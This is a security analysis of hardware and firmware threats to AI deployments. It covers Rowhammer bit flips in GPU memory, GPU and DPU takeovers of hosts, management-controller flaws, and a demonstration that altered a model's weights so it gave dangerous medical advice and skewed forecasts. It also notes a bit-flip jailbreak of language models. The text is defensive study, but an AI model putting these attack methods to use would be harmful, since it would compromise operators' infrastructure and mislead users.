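TechPowerUp's summary of a later update to the NVMe standard lists support for TLS 1.3, the encryption that secure websites use, and a central service for verifying authentication. These make it harder for an outsider to connect or listen in, but it is less clear that they fix what Taranov and colleagues found. NVMe uses TLS for connections over TCP, an ordinary network protocol, but not for RDMA. The researchers had also assumed that authentication would stop unauthorised connections, and their attacks worked on existing connections.

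The update also lets the host supply a separate encryption key with each request, which helps an operator keep customers' data apart. The drive still performs the encryption and therefore receives the keys, so this offers no protection from a hostile drive.

Encryption and hash checks on the host work for remote storage as they do for a local drive, wherever the interference comes from. An intruder who read the remote blocks would obtain only encrypted weights, and altered blocks would fail the hash check. The storage could still become unavailable, so a copy on local drives is useful.

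### Direct transfers into accelerator memory

Encryption and hash checks assume that the host's processor handles the weights on their way to the accelerator. Manufacturers are trying to remove the processor from that path. *Getting flash up close and personal to GPUs* (Mellor, 2026) describes a race to put the fastest flash storage closest to GPU memory. *FMS Storage Ticker* (Mellor, 2026) reports that DDN, a storage company, complains that GPUs often have to rely on the processor to fetch their data, and is working with Nvidia on the problem. Nvidia has also open-sourced cuFile, its software interface for moving data between storage and GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open sources cuFile API* (2026).

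In a direct transfer, the weights bypass the processor, so it can't decrypt or check them. The accelerator could do both after the weights arrive, since each is only arithmetic, but it would need the decryption key. It should also finish the check before the model answers any requests. Otherwise, the operator has to send the weights through main memory and accept slower loading. An operator who turns on direct transfers for speed may not realise that this also removes a security check.

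For direct transfers, the IOMMU must also let the drive write to part of the accelerator's memory, where the readable weights are. Ideally this permission covers only the buffer for the current transfer. But a natural way to speed up these transfers is to put the drive and the accelerator behind one PCIe switch, and the IOMMU may then not separate them. The address translation service described in NVIDIA's design guide may weaken the IOMMU's control further.

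An administrator should therefore check isolation between the two devices as well as between each device and main memory. The result depends on both the software framework and how the switches are arranged.

Another standard, TDISP, would let a device prove its identity to a protected virtual machine and encrypt its traffic over PCIe. Prewitt and colleagues listed support for it in NVMe as unfinished work in 2025, and Sommer and colleagues wrote a year later that it was not yet widely available. They also note that TDISP doesn't protect data at rest on the drive, so the operator would still need encryption and a hash.

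### Drives that do more than store blocks

An ordinary drive stores numbered blocks and does not need information about which file each one belongs to. The host's file system keeps track of file names, folders and permissions. Disk encryption works below the file system, so it can hide these along with the files' contents.

In October 2026 FADU, a South Korean chip company, showed a drive with its own file system. Kwon (2026), in *파두, 파일 직접 처리하는 'FS-SSD' 첫 공개…AI 데이터센터 공략*, reports that the drive's firmware finds files, checks access permissions and translates file addresses, all of which the host's processor and operating system used to do. A GPU can then read or write a file without involving the host's processor or operating system. The requests travel inside standard NVMe commands, according to ServerNews' *FADU представила первый в мире «файлово-семантический SSD»* (2026), and can also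 come from a remote server. FADU plans to build storage servers with no host processor.

This design conflicts with several defences. It can't be used with full-disk encryption such as LUKS or BitLocker, because the drive can't look up a file by name if the host has encrypted the names. Dm-verity and Linux's other block-level checks run in the host's kernel, so requests sent directly from a GPU to the drive bypass them. The drive also controls who may open a file, so a firmware fault could give one customer another customer's file, whereas a fault in an ordinary drive might expose encrypted blocks.

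The developer can still protect the weight files by encrypting and signing them before storing them, and whatever reads them can decrypt and check them. The drive would then have access to a file's name, size and permissions but not its readable contents. Operators have time to prepare. Downing (2026), in *FADU puts the filesystem inside the SSD's flash to bypass host CPUs*, reports that samples will not reach FADU's partners until the third quarter of 2027.

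Samsung's in-drive virtualisation is less of a problem for the secrecy of weights. When a cloud provider moves a running virtual machine between servers, the customer's software should not notice that the drive has changed. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, used to intercept commands to the drive and disguise its identity. TechRadar's *Samsung just gave Google and the AI gang the perfect reason* describes a new NVMe standard, TP4193, that moves this work into the drive. Samsung, which developed the standard with Google and others, announced its part in July 2026. Existing drives can't get the feature through a software update.

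Prewitt and colleagues call the result "a consistent lie" because the drive presents the same identity and features whatever the underlying hardware. Customers could never rely much on a drive's description of itself, since the hostile drive in the 2024 study used any model name its makers chose. Under the new standard, a false description is normal behaviour. The drive also does more of the work of keeping customers apart. Samsung's *SSD Virtualization Expanding Role of SSDs Modern System Architectures* lists key management among the things that may need a virtual version when a customer moves to another drive. This gives the drive a larger role for anyone who relies on its built-in encryption.

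But a drive of this kind still stores blocks, so a customer can still encrypt them inside the virtual machine. Taking the hypervisor out of the path also has a security benefit, because the customer in confidential computing distrusts it. Prewitt and colleagues give this as a reason for the change. The customer then depends less on the host's software and more on the drive's firmware.

*SxSSD* makes that exchange deliberately. The paper starts from the fact that a drive has its own processor and memory, so an attacker who takes over the operating system does not automatically control the firmware. That makes the drive a good place for rules that a compromised host must not be able to change. In the paper's main example, the drive helps the owner recover data after a ransomware attack.

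In the *SxSSD* design, a trusted application installs small programs in the drive to control how the drive manages its flash memory. Every management command carries a code that proves who sent it and a counter that prevents an attacker from repeating an old command. The drive can also report which programs it has installed. In an emulator, the design added 3.74% overhead compared with an ordinary drive.

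The design depends on a key that the manufacturer installs and on genuine firmware, which its designers expect the drive's secure boot to guarantee. Neither protects against a malicious manufacturer. The faults that Brož and colleagues found are a reason for caution even with honest manufacturers, although they tested different drives.

An operator can, to some extent, distrust both the drive and the host. A drive can keep old copies of encrypted blocks without being able to read them, so in principle the operator could encrypt weights on the host and still recover them from the drive after an attack on the host. The check for outdated versions would then need an exception that only an administrator could authorise, because recovery means accepting an old version on purpose.

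## Can a misbehaving accelerator take over its host?

An accelerator has the features that let the NVMe drive in the 2024 study take over a computer. It reads and writes main memory by DMA, and it has its own processor and firmware. In an Nvidia GPU, a small built-in processor starts the chip, manages its resources and exchanges messages with the driver through main memory.

Researchers have shown that a misbehaving GPU can also take over its host, even with the IOMMU on. But the GPUs in their experiments were ordinary products that a user's program had corrupted, whereas the drive was hostile from the start.

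A GPU's driver is much larger than a drive's because it has more to do. An NVMe driver mostly passes on requests for numbered blocks, while a GPU driver divides up the GPU's memory, switches between programs, submits their commands and isolates the programs from one another. It therefore shares more data structures with the device, and a mistake in handling any of them could let the GPU compromise the host.

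A drive normally runs only its maker's firmware, but a GPU also runs programs that its users write. Several users can share one GPU by taking turns or by running programs at the same time. The GPU keeps their programs apart with page tables, which record which parts of memory each program may use. Nvidia's GPUs hold these tables in the same memory as the users' data, so a memory error can corrupt the tables and break this separation.

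### Bit flips in GPU memory

A memory cell stores a bit as an electric charge, which slowly leaks away. GDDR6, the memory on many graphics and workstation cards, therefore refreshes every row of cells at least once every 32 milliseconds. Rowhammer makes the charge leak faster, so a bit can flip before the next refresh, even in cells the attacker has no permission to write to. Memory makers have added defences that refresh rows more often when neighbouring rows are accessed heavily, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

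*GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on an Nvidia GPU, an RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6. The attacker was another user of the same GPU who wanted to damage the victim's model. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, accuracy could fall from 80% to 0.1%, and flipping a single bit in one weight could cause a massive drop.

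One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store weights. A common 16-bit format represents each number as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. If the highest bit of the exponent flips from 0 to 1, the number grows by a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 would become about 655 and could swamp the other weights in the same calculation.

The models were image classifiers, which are far smaller than a frontier language model, and the attacker could not aim the bit flips precisely. The attack could ruin a model but not copy it. More precise flips could be more dangerous. *GPUBreach* cites a separate study, PrisonBreak, that jailbroke large language models (made them ignore their safety restrictions) by flipping at most 25 chosen bits.

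Nvidia responded in July 2025 by urging customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which can repair a flipped bit (The Hacker News, 2025).

### From the GPU to the host

Three attacks disclosed in April 2026 went much further. Each began with a program running without administrator rights on a GPU with error correction off. The program flipped bits to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which gave it access to all of the GPU's memory. It could then use the GPU's DMA to reach the host.

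*GPUHammer* had tested one card and found only eight bit flips, so Hu, Brown and colleagues tested more cards in *GDDRHammer* to learn how common the fault was. They found flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards, ranging from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte of memory tested, and none on eight cards from Nvidia's newer Ada generation. Their full attack gave a user's program control of all the host's main memory in 63 seconds on average.

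Wan, Guo and colleagues did the same in *GeForge* with the GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports 1,171 bit flips on that card.

According to a later comparison in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), both attacks needed the IOMMU to be off. They are therefore the closest match to the hostile drive's timed takeovers. Hu and colleagues used a recent AMD server processor and Ubuntu 24.04.3, so newer hardware and software do not guarantee protection.

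*GPUBreach* matters more for this comparison because it took control of the host with the IOMMU on. The card was again an RTX A6000. The IOMMU kept the compromised GPU out of the kernel's private memory, but it has to let the GPU write to the memory shared with the driver.

Normally, only the GPU's management hardware writes to these shared areas, and Nvidia's driver treated the contents as correct. The researchers found dozens of places where the driver used a value from the GPU without checking it. If software doesn't check that a size or position is within range, it can write outside the memory set aside for the data. The GPU could not change the kernel's private memory directly, but it could make the driver do so by supplying false values.

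The user's program gained full control of the host. The GPU needed a reset afterwards, but the host kept running normally. The researchers assumed that the attacker could find the kernel's location in memory by some other method.

An administrator can fix the weakness that *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* exploited by turning on the IOMMU. Fixing the one that *GPUBreach* exploited requires a change to the driver. *Thunderclap* showed operating systems exposing more memory than a device needed, but the attack in *GPUBreach* used only memory that the GPU did need. An accelerator that doesn't follow the protocol can therefore do as much harm as one with unrestricted access to memory.

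*GPUBreach* recommends that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted. The driver would copy each value into private memory, where the GPU can no longer change it, and check the copy before using it. Sommer and colleagues hardened an NVMe driver in a similar way, but a GPU driver has many more values to check. Nvidia maintains this driver outside the main Linux kernel, so fixing it is mostly up to Nvidia. The researchers told Nvidia about the attack in November 2025, and it replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

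### What the attacker can do without the host

An attacker who wants model weights may not need to take over the host. *GPUBreach* also copied a language model's weights from the memory of a GPU that was running the model for another user. In another test, it recovered private encryption keys in 44 of 1,000 attempts, even though each key was in GPU memory for less than a millisecond. This is a concern for any design in which the accelerator decrypts the weights, because the accelerator must hold a key to do so.

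The researchers also damaged models without changing their weights. They altered one instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS, an Nvidia math library that much AI software uses. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Even a hash of the weights in GPU memory would still have matched.

When a model is spread over several accelerators, an attacker who controls one GPU gets only that GPU's share. Taking over the host may also give the attacker the rest of the model, along with any readable copy in main memory.

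### Does error-correcting memory solve the problem?

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data. Lin and colleagues inferred that the cards they studied use one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. The GPU can correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. Three flipped bits can look the same as a single error elsewhere in the block. The GPU then "corrects" a fourth bit, records a successful repair and keeps using the corrupted data.

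Error correction was a good defence for about a year. The earlier attacks produced so few bit flips that two in the same block were unlikely, and The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* judges that Nvidia's advice was correct for the attacks of the time. But error correction takes up about 6% of the memory on these cards and slows them by up to 10%, and *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers renting out cards with it off by default.

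Lin and colleagues then produced far more flips, again starting from an ordinary user's program. They tested the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, all with GDDR6. With error correction off, they found between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, up to 500 times as many as *GDDRHammer* had reported. Across the four cards, 387 blocks had two flips, and two blocks had three.

They could test error correction only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other cards did not let customers turn it on. They produced 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, and one triple error that it treated as corrected.

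A detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The researchers could cause about one such error an hour. If a cloud provider takes about 20 minutes to restore a server, the card would be out of use for roughly five and a half hours a day. After 18 hours, the A6000 had logged enough errors to qualify as defective under Nvidia's returns policy, so a dishonest customer might be able to wear out a card on purpose and claim a new one.

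The silent triple error gave the researchers full control of the host even with error correction and the IOMMU on, because they could use the driver weakness from *GPUBreach*. Detected errors could also lead to control of the host because the GPU did not stop the attacker's program immediately, but this worked only with the IOMMU off. The researchers took about four days to find usable errors on the card, then less than two minutes to gain access to protected memory.

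| Attack | Nvidia cards affected | Error correction | IOMMU | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | RTX A6000 | Off | Not relevant | Ruined another user's model |
| *GDDRHammer* | RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Control of the host |
| *GeForge* | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Control of the host |
| *GPUBreach* | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Control of the host |
| *GPUThor* | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | On (A6000 only) | On for the silent error, off for detected errors | Control of the host |

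Nvidia updated its guidance in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, Nvidia now advises customers to combine error correction with an IOMMU, use data-centre products where they need more assurance, review how they share GPUs, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. OSG also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit a takeover of the host.

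That advice is reasonable but incomplete. With the IOMMU off, 26 of the 94 detected errors were suitable for an attack. The attacker needed a silent error when it was on, and the researchers found only one across four of the card's memory banks. The IOMMU makes the attack much harder, but one silent error may be enough as long as the driver accepts false values from the GPU.

Monitoring has limits too. A burst of corrected errors is a useful warning, but Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The GPU retires a faulty row of memory when it detects an error, but a silent error doesn't trigger this.

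A more lasting fix would have to change the memory or the way the GPU protects its page tables. Memory chips could count how often each row is accessed and refresh neighbouring rows before their bits flip. The GPU could also attach a cryptographic code to each page-table entry and reject any entry that has changed. *GPUBreach* suggests a simpler step, in which the driver keeps page tables physically away from users' data.

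### Data-centre chips and other accelerators

The evidence on Rowhammer is weakest for the chips that run the largest models. Those chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. None of the five attacks flipped bits in HBM.

Lin and colleagues tested one GPU with HBM, the older A30 data-centre card, and found no bit flips. They also found none on three data-centre cards without HBM, the A10, L4 and L40. The A10 belongs to the same chip family as the vulnerable cards and also uses GDDR6, so memory type alone does not explain which cards are vulnerable.

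These negative results are only mildly reassuring. The researchers tested 1 GB of memory on each card, using access patterns they had developed on other card models. They say the cards may not be vulnerable, or may have different defences that require a more sophisticated attack to bypass. They did not test Hopper or Blackwell, Nvidia's more recent data-centre generations.

TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Nvidia's advice to turn on error correction covers both generations, but the advice doesn't show that either is vulnerable. TechSpot also reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory chips use it automatically. This should help, although *GPUBreach* notes that similar protection has not stopped Rowhammer in computers' main memory. Nvidia's server GPUs since the A100 can also confine a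 detected error to the program it affects, so other users' programs can keep running.

The driver weakness is more widespread than the bit flips. *GPUBreach* repeated the last part of its attack on an L4 and a laptop GPU. Neither card had produced real bit flips, so the paper simulated them, and the compromised GPU still took over the host. The paper found the same weakness across a wide range of driver versions and concluded that it did not depend on the GPU model. Better memory would make it harder for a user's program to corrupt a data-centre GPU, but it would not protect the host from a GPU compromised in another way.

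All five attacks were on Nvidia GPUs. Google's TPUs and AMD's MI300X also use HBM, but with different memory controllers and drivers, so the results reveal little about whether those chips are safer. There is some reason to expect weaknesses in other drivers. *GPUBreach* cites earlier research in which ordinary apps took control of phones through faults in the drivers for Arm's and Qualcomm's GPUs. Those apps exploited the faults directly, without making the GPU misbehave, so the research is only indirect evidence about whether those drivers could withstand a hostile chip.

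### How close is this to a hostile drive?

Most of the GPU researchers' difficulties came from having to corrupt a device they did not control. An attacker who already controlled the accelerator would not need Rowhammer, so error correction, better memory and differences between cards would not be obstacles.

Therefore, only *GPUBreach*'s takeover of the host by an already compromised GPU applies to a hostile accelerator. That takeover is good evidence that a hostile Nvidia GPU could take over a host with the IOMMU on, at least with the drivers the researchers tested. A GPU with malicious firmware should be able to do at least as much, since the firmware normally writes many of the messages that the driver failed to check. This is an inference, because none of the five teams built a hostile GPU.

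Unlike a drive, an accelerator doesn't supply the host's operating system, so it cannot attack through stored files. It has to attack a host that is already running, through whatever memory the driver shares with the accelerator.

For an operator, the largest difference is that anyone allowed to run a program on a vulnerable GPU can carry out a Rowhammer attack, without access to the supply chain or the firmware. Buying from a trusted supplier does not prevent it, and attestation would not detect it, because the hardware and firmware are genuine. Removing the attacker's program and resetting the GPU should make the GPU trustworthy again, whereas a hostile drive has to be replaced. The reset would not undo any control the attacker had gained over the host.

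A developer that runs only its own software on its own accelerators is therefore much less exposed to these attacks than a company that rents its accelerators to others. An outsider would first have to get a program onto the developer's machines, perhaps through a compromised software library or an employee's account.

The risk to a cloud provider depends on how it shares its GPUs. *GPUBreach* concentrates on workstations and on containers, which separate customers' software but share one operating system and one GPU driver. A customer who takes over the host through that driver can reach everyone else on the machine. If the provider instead gives each customer a virtual machine and an entire GPU, the driver usually runs inside the virtual machine. An attacker who exploited the same weakness would then control only the virtual machine they were already renting, and would still have to break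 out of it to reach the provider's host.

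## Can firmware and management controllers alter a running model?

The attacks on GPUs began with a user's program. A server also contains many small computers that run no user programs and that the operating system has little control over. Some of them can change main memory or determine what software the host starts. A hostile one might therefore alter a model after the host has checked and loaded the weights.

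### The other computers in a server

Almost every complex part of a server runs its own firmware. The motherboard's firmware starts the machine, and the drives, network cards, accelerators, switches and power supplies have firmware too, often from different makers. Eclypsium, which sells firmware-checking tools, counts dozens of components and thousands of binaries (files of compiled code) in a single AI server.

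The management controller is the most powerful of these small computers. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) describes it as having its own firmware, operating system and network address. It works even when the server is off. An administrator can use it remotely to restart the server, reinstall the operating system, change the motherboard's settings and update other firmware. Security software on the host can't monitor these actions because the controller runs below the host's operating system.

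In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, Nvidia's security researchers report that they took control of a host's operating system from its management controller without any password for the host. They could read the host's files because its drive was unencrypted. They also confirmed that the controller could turn off Secure Boot.

Most of these powers take effect when the server starts, and an operator would probably notice a restart because it interrupts the running model. A data processing unit (DPU) offers a more direct route to a running model. It is a network card with its own processors and operating system that takes over networking, storage and security work from the host. Like the hostile drive, it is a PCIe device that uses DMA. Cloud providers often rely on DPUs to separate customers from the provider's own network, so they tend to trust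 the DPU more than the host.

### Why a check at loading says nothing about later changes

A signed weight file lets the host confirm that it has loaded the right model, but the check covers only the bytes the host read at that moment. The weights may then stay in accelerator memory for weeks, and servers do not normally check them again. The developer's hash may not work for a second check, because accelerators often arrange the weights differently from the file.

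The Eclypsium report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) calls this an "integrity gap". The gap extends beyond the weights, because memory also holds adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model) and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Someone could alter the model's behaviour by changing the system prompt, without changing any weights.

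Changes in memory are also hard to investigate afterwards. The file on the drive is still unaltered, and reloading it erases both the altered copy and the evidence of the change. Reloading does not repair the component that made the change, so that component could alter the model again.

### The October 2026 demonstration

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report on altering a model through the hardware and firmware it runs on. Nvidia was a partner in the demonstration, according to the company's announcement, Garland's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). CNN reported the story first, in Lyngaas's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (2026).

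Researchers remotely changed a model's weights and altered its answers on two subjects. In one case, it gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and in the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of getting medical help immediately. 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

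Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, explains that the attacker needed prior access to a DPU or a management controller, and that the relevant security settings had to be off. From the DPU, an attacker could then read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

Eclypsium's research is probably the closest match to the 2024 drive study among published work on AI servers. In both cases the attacker controls a device with DMA, and the host doesn't restrict the device's access to memory. The people who built the drive used that access to take over the operating system, while Eclypsium's researchers used it to change what a model told its users, which would be harder to notice than a crash or a large theft of data.

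The damage in the *GPUHammer* experiments made a model almost useless, which an operator would quickly notice. Altering two kinds of answer would be harder to notice, so a model that gives bad advice on one subject could stay in service for much longer.

Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes another possibility from the report, that an attacker could make a small change that biases a model towards writing insecure code. Geller also writes that the easiest target is the host itself, with its operating system and graphics drivers. An attacker who already controls the host may not need the firmware.

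The demonstration started from a compromised component, so it doesn't show how an attacker would get that far. It also isn't evidence that anyone has altered a commercial chatbot this way. Neither Kalaycı nor 何 names the model, gives its size, or reports the Taiwan forecast before and after the change. That makes it hard to tell how well the method would work on a frontier model spread over many accelerators, where an attacker would have to find the right weights on the right chips. Eclypsium says the problem is not specific to Nvidia, but it used an Nvidia platform for the demonstration.

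Both accounts describe altered answers, not stolen weights. Access that allows an attacker to read memory could also expose the weights to copying.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells firmware security for AI servers. It also has a business connection with Nvidia, whose Inception programme for start-ups it joined in December 2025. However, two independent hardware security specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible, and Eclypsium briefed the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The earlier research on DMA also makes the basic claim easy to believe, because a device that can write to any part of memory can write to the part that holds a model.

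### Do memory-access protections block it?

According to 何, Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block this route. The reply is consistent with the demonstration, which required security settings to be off. An IOMMU that confined the DPU to the memory it needed would stop it from searching the rest of main memory for a model.

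However, this protection works only if the IOMMU is on, and an operator can't assume that it is, because defaults vary between motherboards and operating systems. Recent versions of Ubuntu turn on Intel's IOMMU, so a news report quoted by Schneier on Security in May 2026 was too general when it stated that the IOMMU is off by default in motherboard settings. Kalaycı reports a similar caution from Eclypsium, that the controls work only as well as they are configured.

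Nvidia's own research on management controllers makes the reply less reassuring. A controller that can change the motherboard's settings can affect any protection that depends on them. The IOMMU protection in the drive study had a similar problem, because the operating system that turned it on came from the drive. An operator who relies on an IOMMU to confine a DPU therefore has to secure the management controller as well.

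A DPU that delivers weights directly to an accelerator needs permission to write to some of the accelerator's memory, and the IOMMU would not stop the DPU from delivering altered weights.

Nvidia's reply therefore fairly describes the route used in the demonstration, but it would be too optimistic as a general assurance about DPUs and management controllers, particularly for servers whose settings nobody has checked.

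### Could an attacker get this access?

There is good evidence that attackers can take over management controllers. The best-known case is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the controller firmware that American Megatrends (AMI) supplies to many server makers. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025, and it let a remote attacker bypass the login, according to TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk*.

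AMI released a fix that month, but server makers had to include it in their own updates before customers could install it. In June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The flaw's record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, links to several news reports that attackers exploited it. CISA's list doesn't identify victims, so the entry isn't evidence of an attack on an AI developer.

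Nvidia reviewed controller firmware that also came from AMI. Its researchers found 18 vulnerabilities and built working attacks for nine of them. The firmware also lacked several standard protections against memory errors, which made attacks easier. Nvidia gave AMI the technical details, and AMI fixed the faults and coordinated updates with its customers. Because the firmware is common in data centres, the faults affected far more than Nvidia's own products.

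AI servers have had serious faults of this type before. Eclypsium cites a vulnerability in the management controller of Nvidia's DGX A100 that let an attacker run code without logging in. It had a severity score of 9.3, and Nvidia fixed it in January 2024.

The problem extends beyond AMI. In August 2026, runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* announced new vulnerabilities in eight families of controllers, including those from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro, as well as the open-source OpenBMC. The following month, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that allowed attackers to bypass the login or gain more privileges. Publishing the source code makes firmware easier to inspect, but it evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will find the faults early.

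Many of these faults matter only if the attacker can reach the controller over a network. Operators are supposed to keep controllers on a separate network, but some do not. Researchers at Lava scanned the public internet in May 2026 and found 36,872 management interfaces that used IPMI, an old standard for remote management. BTW Media reports that 24,650 of them, or 67%, gave out data derived from a password before login. That weakness has been public since 2013. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) attributes it to the standard, so an ordinary firmware fix may not remove it.

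Only two of the exposed systems belonged to a GPU provider, which later fixed the problem. The overall total counts internet addresses on one day, which may not correspond to separate servers. The finding suggests that AI companies make the same mistakes as everyone else, but it isn't evidence about the leading developers, who presumably take more care.

Renting out whole servers creates another risk, because the customer starts with control of the host. In 2019, Eclypsium found that altered controller firmware could remain on a rented server after it was cleaned for the next customer. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (July 2026) describes a related vulnerability in Ironic, a system for managing physical servers. It let someone with permission to deploy a server send commands to that server's management controller. Corrected versions of Ironic are available.

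Together, these cases make it plausible that a capable attacker could meet one of the demonstration's conditions. They provide much less evidence about DPUs, which have the more direct route to memory. An attacker who reached a controller would still need to find a server with weak settings or weaken a server's settings.

Nvidia gives operators fairly conventional advice, which is to put controllers on an isolated network, install updates promptly, log changes to firmware and settings, and ask suppliers how they build and test their firmware. Most of this costs little compared with an AI server, and it would have prevented the exposure that Lava measured.

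### Defences, and what happens if the vendor is compromised

Operators have several ways to detect altered firmware, but most rely on the vendor. An insider at the vendor, or an attacker who breaks into it, can produce malicious firmware that looks like an ordinary release. The table shows how much each defence helps.

| Defence | Detects firmware that an outsider altered? | Detects malicious firmware from the vendor? | Detects weights that change after loading? |
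|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Yes | No | No |
| Hardware root of trust | Yes | Only if someone else must also approve the firmware | No |
| Measured boot | Yes | Only if it differs from firmware the owner has reason to trust | No |
| Checks on weights during operation | Only if the firmware changes the weights | Only if the firmware changes the weights | Yes, if the check itself is trustworthy |

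Signed firmware works much like a signed weight file, except that the device itself checks the vendor's signature and rejects any release without a valid one. This stops outsiders from installing their own firmware, provided the device enforces the check.

Firmware with a valid signature can still have faults. The MegaRAC vulnerability was in AMI's own code, so a signature on that code would have been valid. Older releases with known faults also have valid signatures, so devices should refuse to install them. Signature checks don't protect against an attacker who steals the vendor's private key or inserts code before the vendor signs a release.

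**A hardware root of trust** checks the first piece of firmware. It is a small, separate part of a chip that starts before the rest and runs code the manufacturer fixed permanently in the silicon. Software on the host can't rewrite that code, so taking over the operating system is not enough to disable the check.

Caliptra is an open-source design for such a component, developed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia for processors, accelerators and other data-centre chips. When the chip starts, Caliptra checks the signature on its own firmware and then records which other firmware the chip loads. It also gives the chip its own identity, which the chip can use to sign statements about that record.

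The design allows the chip's owner to countersign Caliptra's firmware. A cloud provider that uses this feature can refuse a release it hasn't reviewed, even if the vendor's signature is valid. This protects against a stolen vendor key if the provider notices something wrong in the release. The countersignature covers Caliptra's own firmware, but not necessarily everything else on the chip.

A malicious chipmaker is harder to guard against because, although anyone can inspect Caliptra's published design, a buyer can't easily confirm that a finished chip follows it. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) argues for anchoring the security of AI accelerators in hardware because software defences are not enough against attacks on the infrastructure below them. Anchoring security in hardware leaves the operator with fewer things to trust, but the operator must still trust the chipmaker. The Trusted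 Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* similarly lists the vendor's endorsement of each device's identity as one of the things attestation depends on.

**Measured boot** records what a machine starts instead of blocking it. Before each piece of firmware or software runs, the previous piece computes its hash and sends it to a protected chip. The chip combines the new hash with the value it already holds:

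new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

Software can add to this record but can't set it to a chosen value. If an honest first stage measures malicious firmware before it starts, the firmware can't remove its own hash. The owner can then detect the change by comparing the final value with the expected one.

The expected hash in measured boot usually comes from the vendor. If the vendor releases malicious firmware to everyone and publishes the matching hash, measured boot won't detect it. Measured boot is more useful against a targeted attack. If someone with the vendor's signing key prepares special firmware for one AI developer's servers, the signature will be valid, but the measurements will differ from those from other customers' supposedly identical machines.

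An owner can make this comparison only with good records. Eclypsium recommends that operators set a standard firmware configuration for their GPUs and network equipment and monitor for deviations from it. The advice is sensible, though Eclypsium sells products for doing this. The comparison doesn't help if every machine in the fleet has the same malicious firmware, or if the component that takes the measurements is malicious.

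All three methods cover the code that a machine loads. A management controller could start with genuine firmware and pass every check, but an attacker could take it over an hour later through a flaw in that firmware, and the start-up record would still be correct.

### Checking weights while the model runs

To detect a later change, an operator has to examine memory while the model is in use. The simplest method is to hash the weights in accelerator memory immediately after a verified load and again at intervals. The weights of a deployed model should not change, so any difference between the hashes is suspicious.

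The amount of data makes a full check slow. DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 217 GB on each of four accelerators. At the 1 GB/s that Sommer and colleagues measured for SHA-256, checking one accelerator would take more than three and a half minutes, while Eclypsium's demonstration reportedly needed less than one minute. Splitting the work over many cores, or doing it on the accelerator, would be faster but would take resources from the model. A full check also misses any change that someone makes and reverses between checks.

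Checking a random sample of the weights takes less work than checking all of them and can detect widespread damage, but it will probably miss a small, deliberate edit. If an attacker alters a fraction *p* of the blocks and the operator checks *n* random blocks, the chance of finding at least one altered block is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1% of the blocks altered, 300 samples give a 95% chance of detection. With one block in a million altered, the same 300 samples give a chance of about 0.03%.

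*Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a laboratory attack in which a malicious software module changed a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupted its answers. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, a company that sells GPU monitoring. They explain that security tools focused on the host's processor miss this kind of attack. Their sensor traces each program that runs on the GPU back to the code that started it, and they are also developing a way to detect the weight changes directly.

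This could help an operator find both a change and its cause. The company describes detecting weight changes as ongoing research, so it is too early to rely on it. The sensor also looks for activity that starts in software on the host, so a change made directly by a DPU or another device might not leave the same traces.

Operators can also regularly ask the model a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with earlier ones. This takes little effort and can detect changes to the system prompt and surrounding software as well as the weights. But it would probably miss a narrow alteration. A test set without a question about chest pain might not have revealed the change in Eclypsium's medical example.

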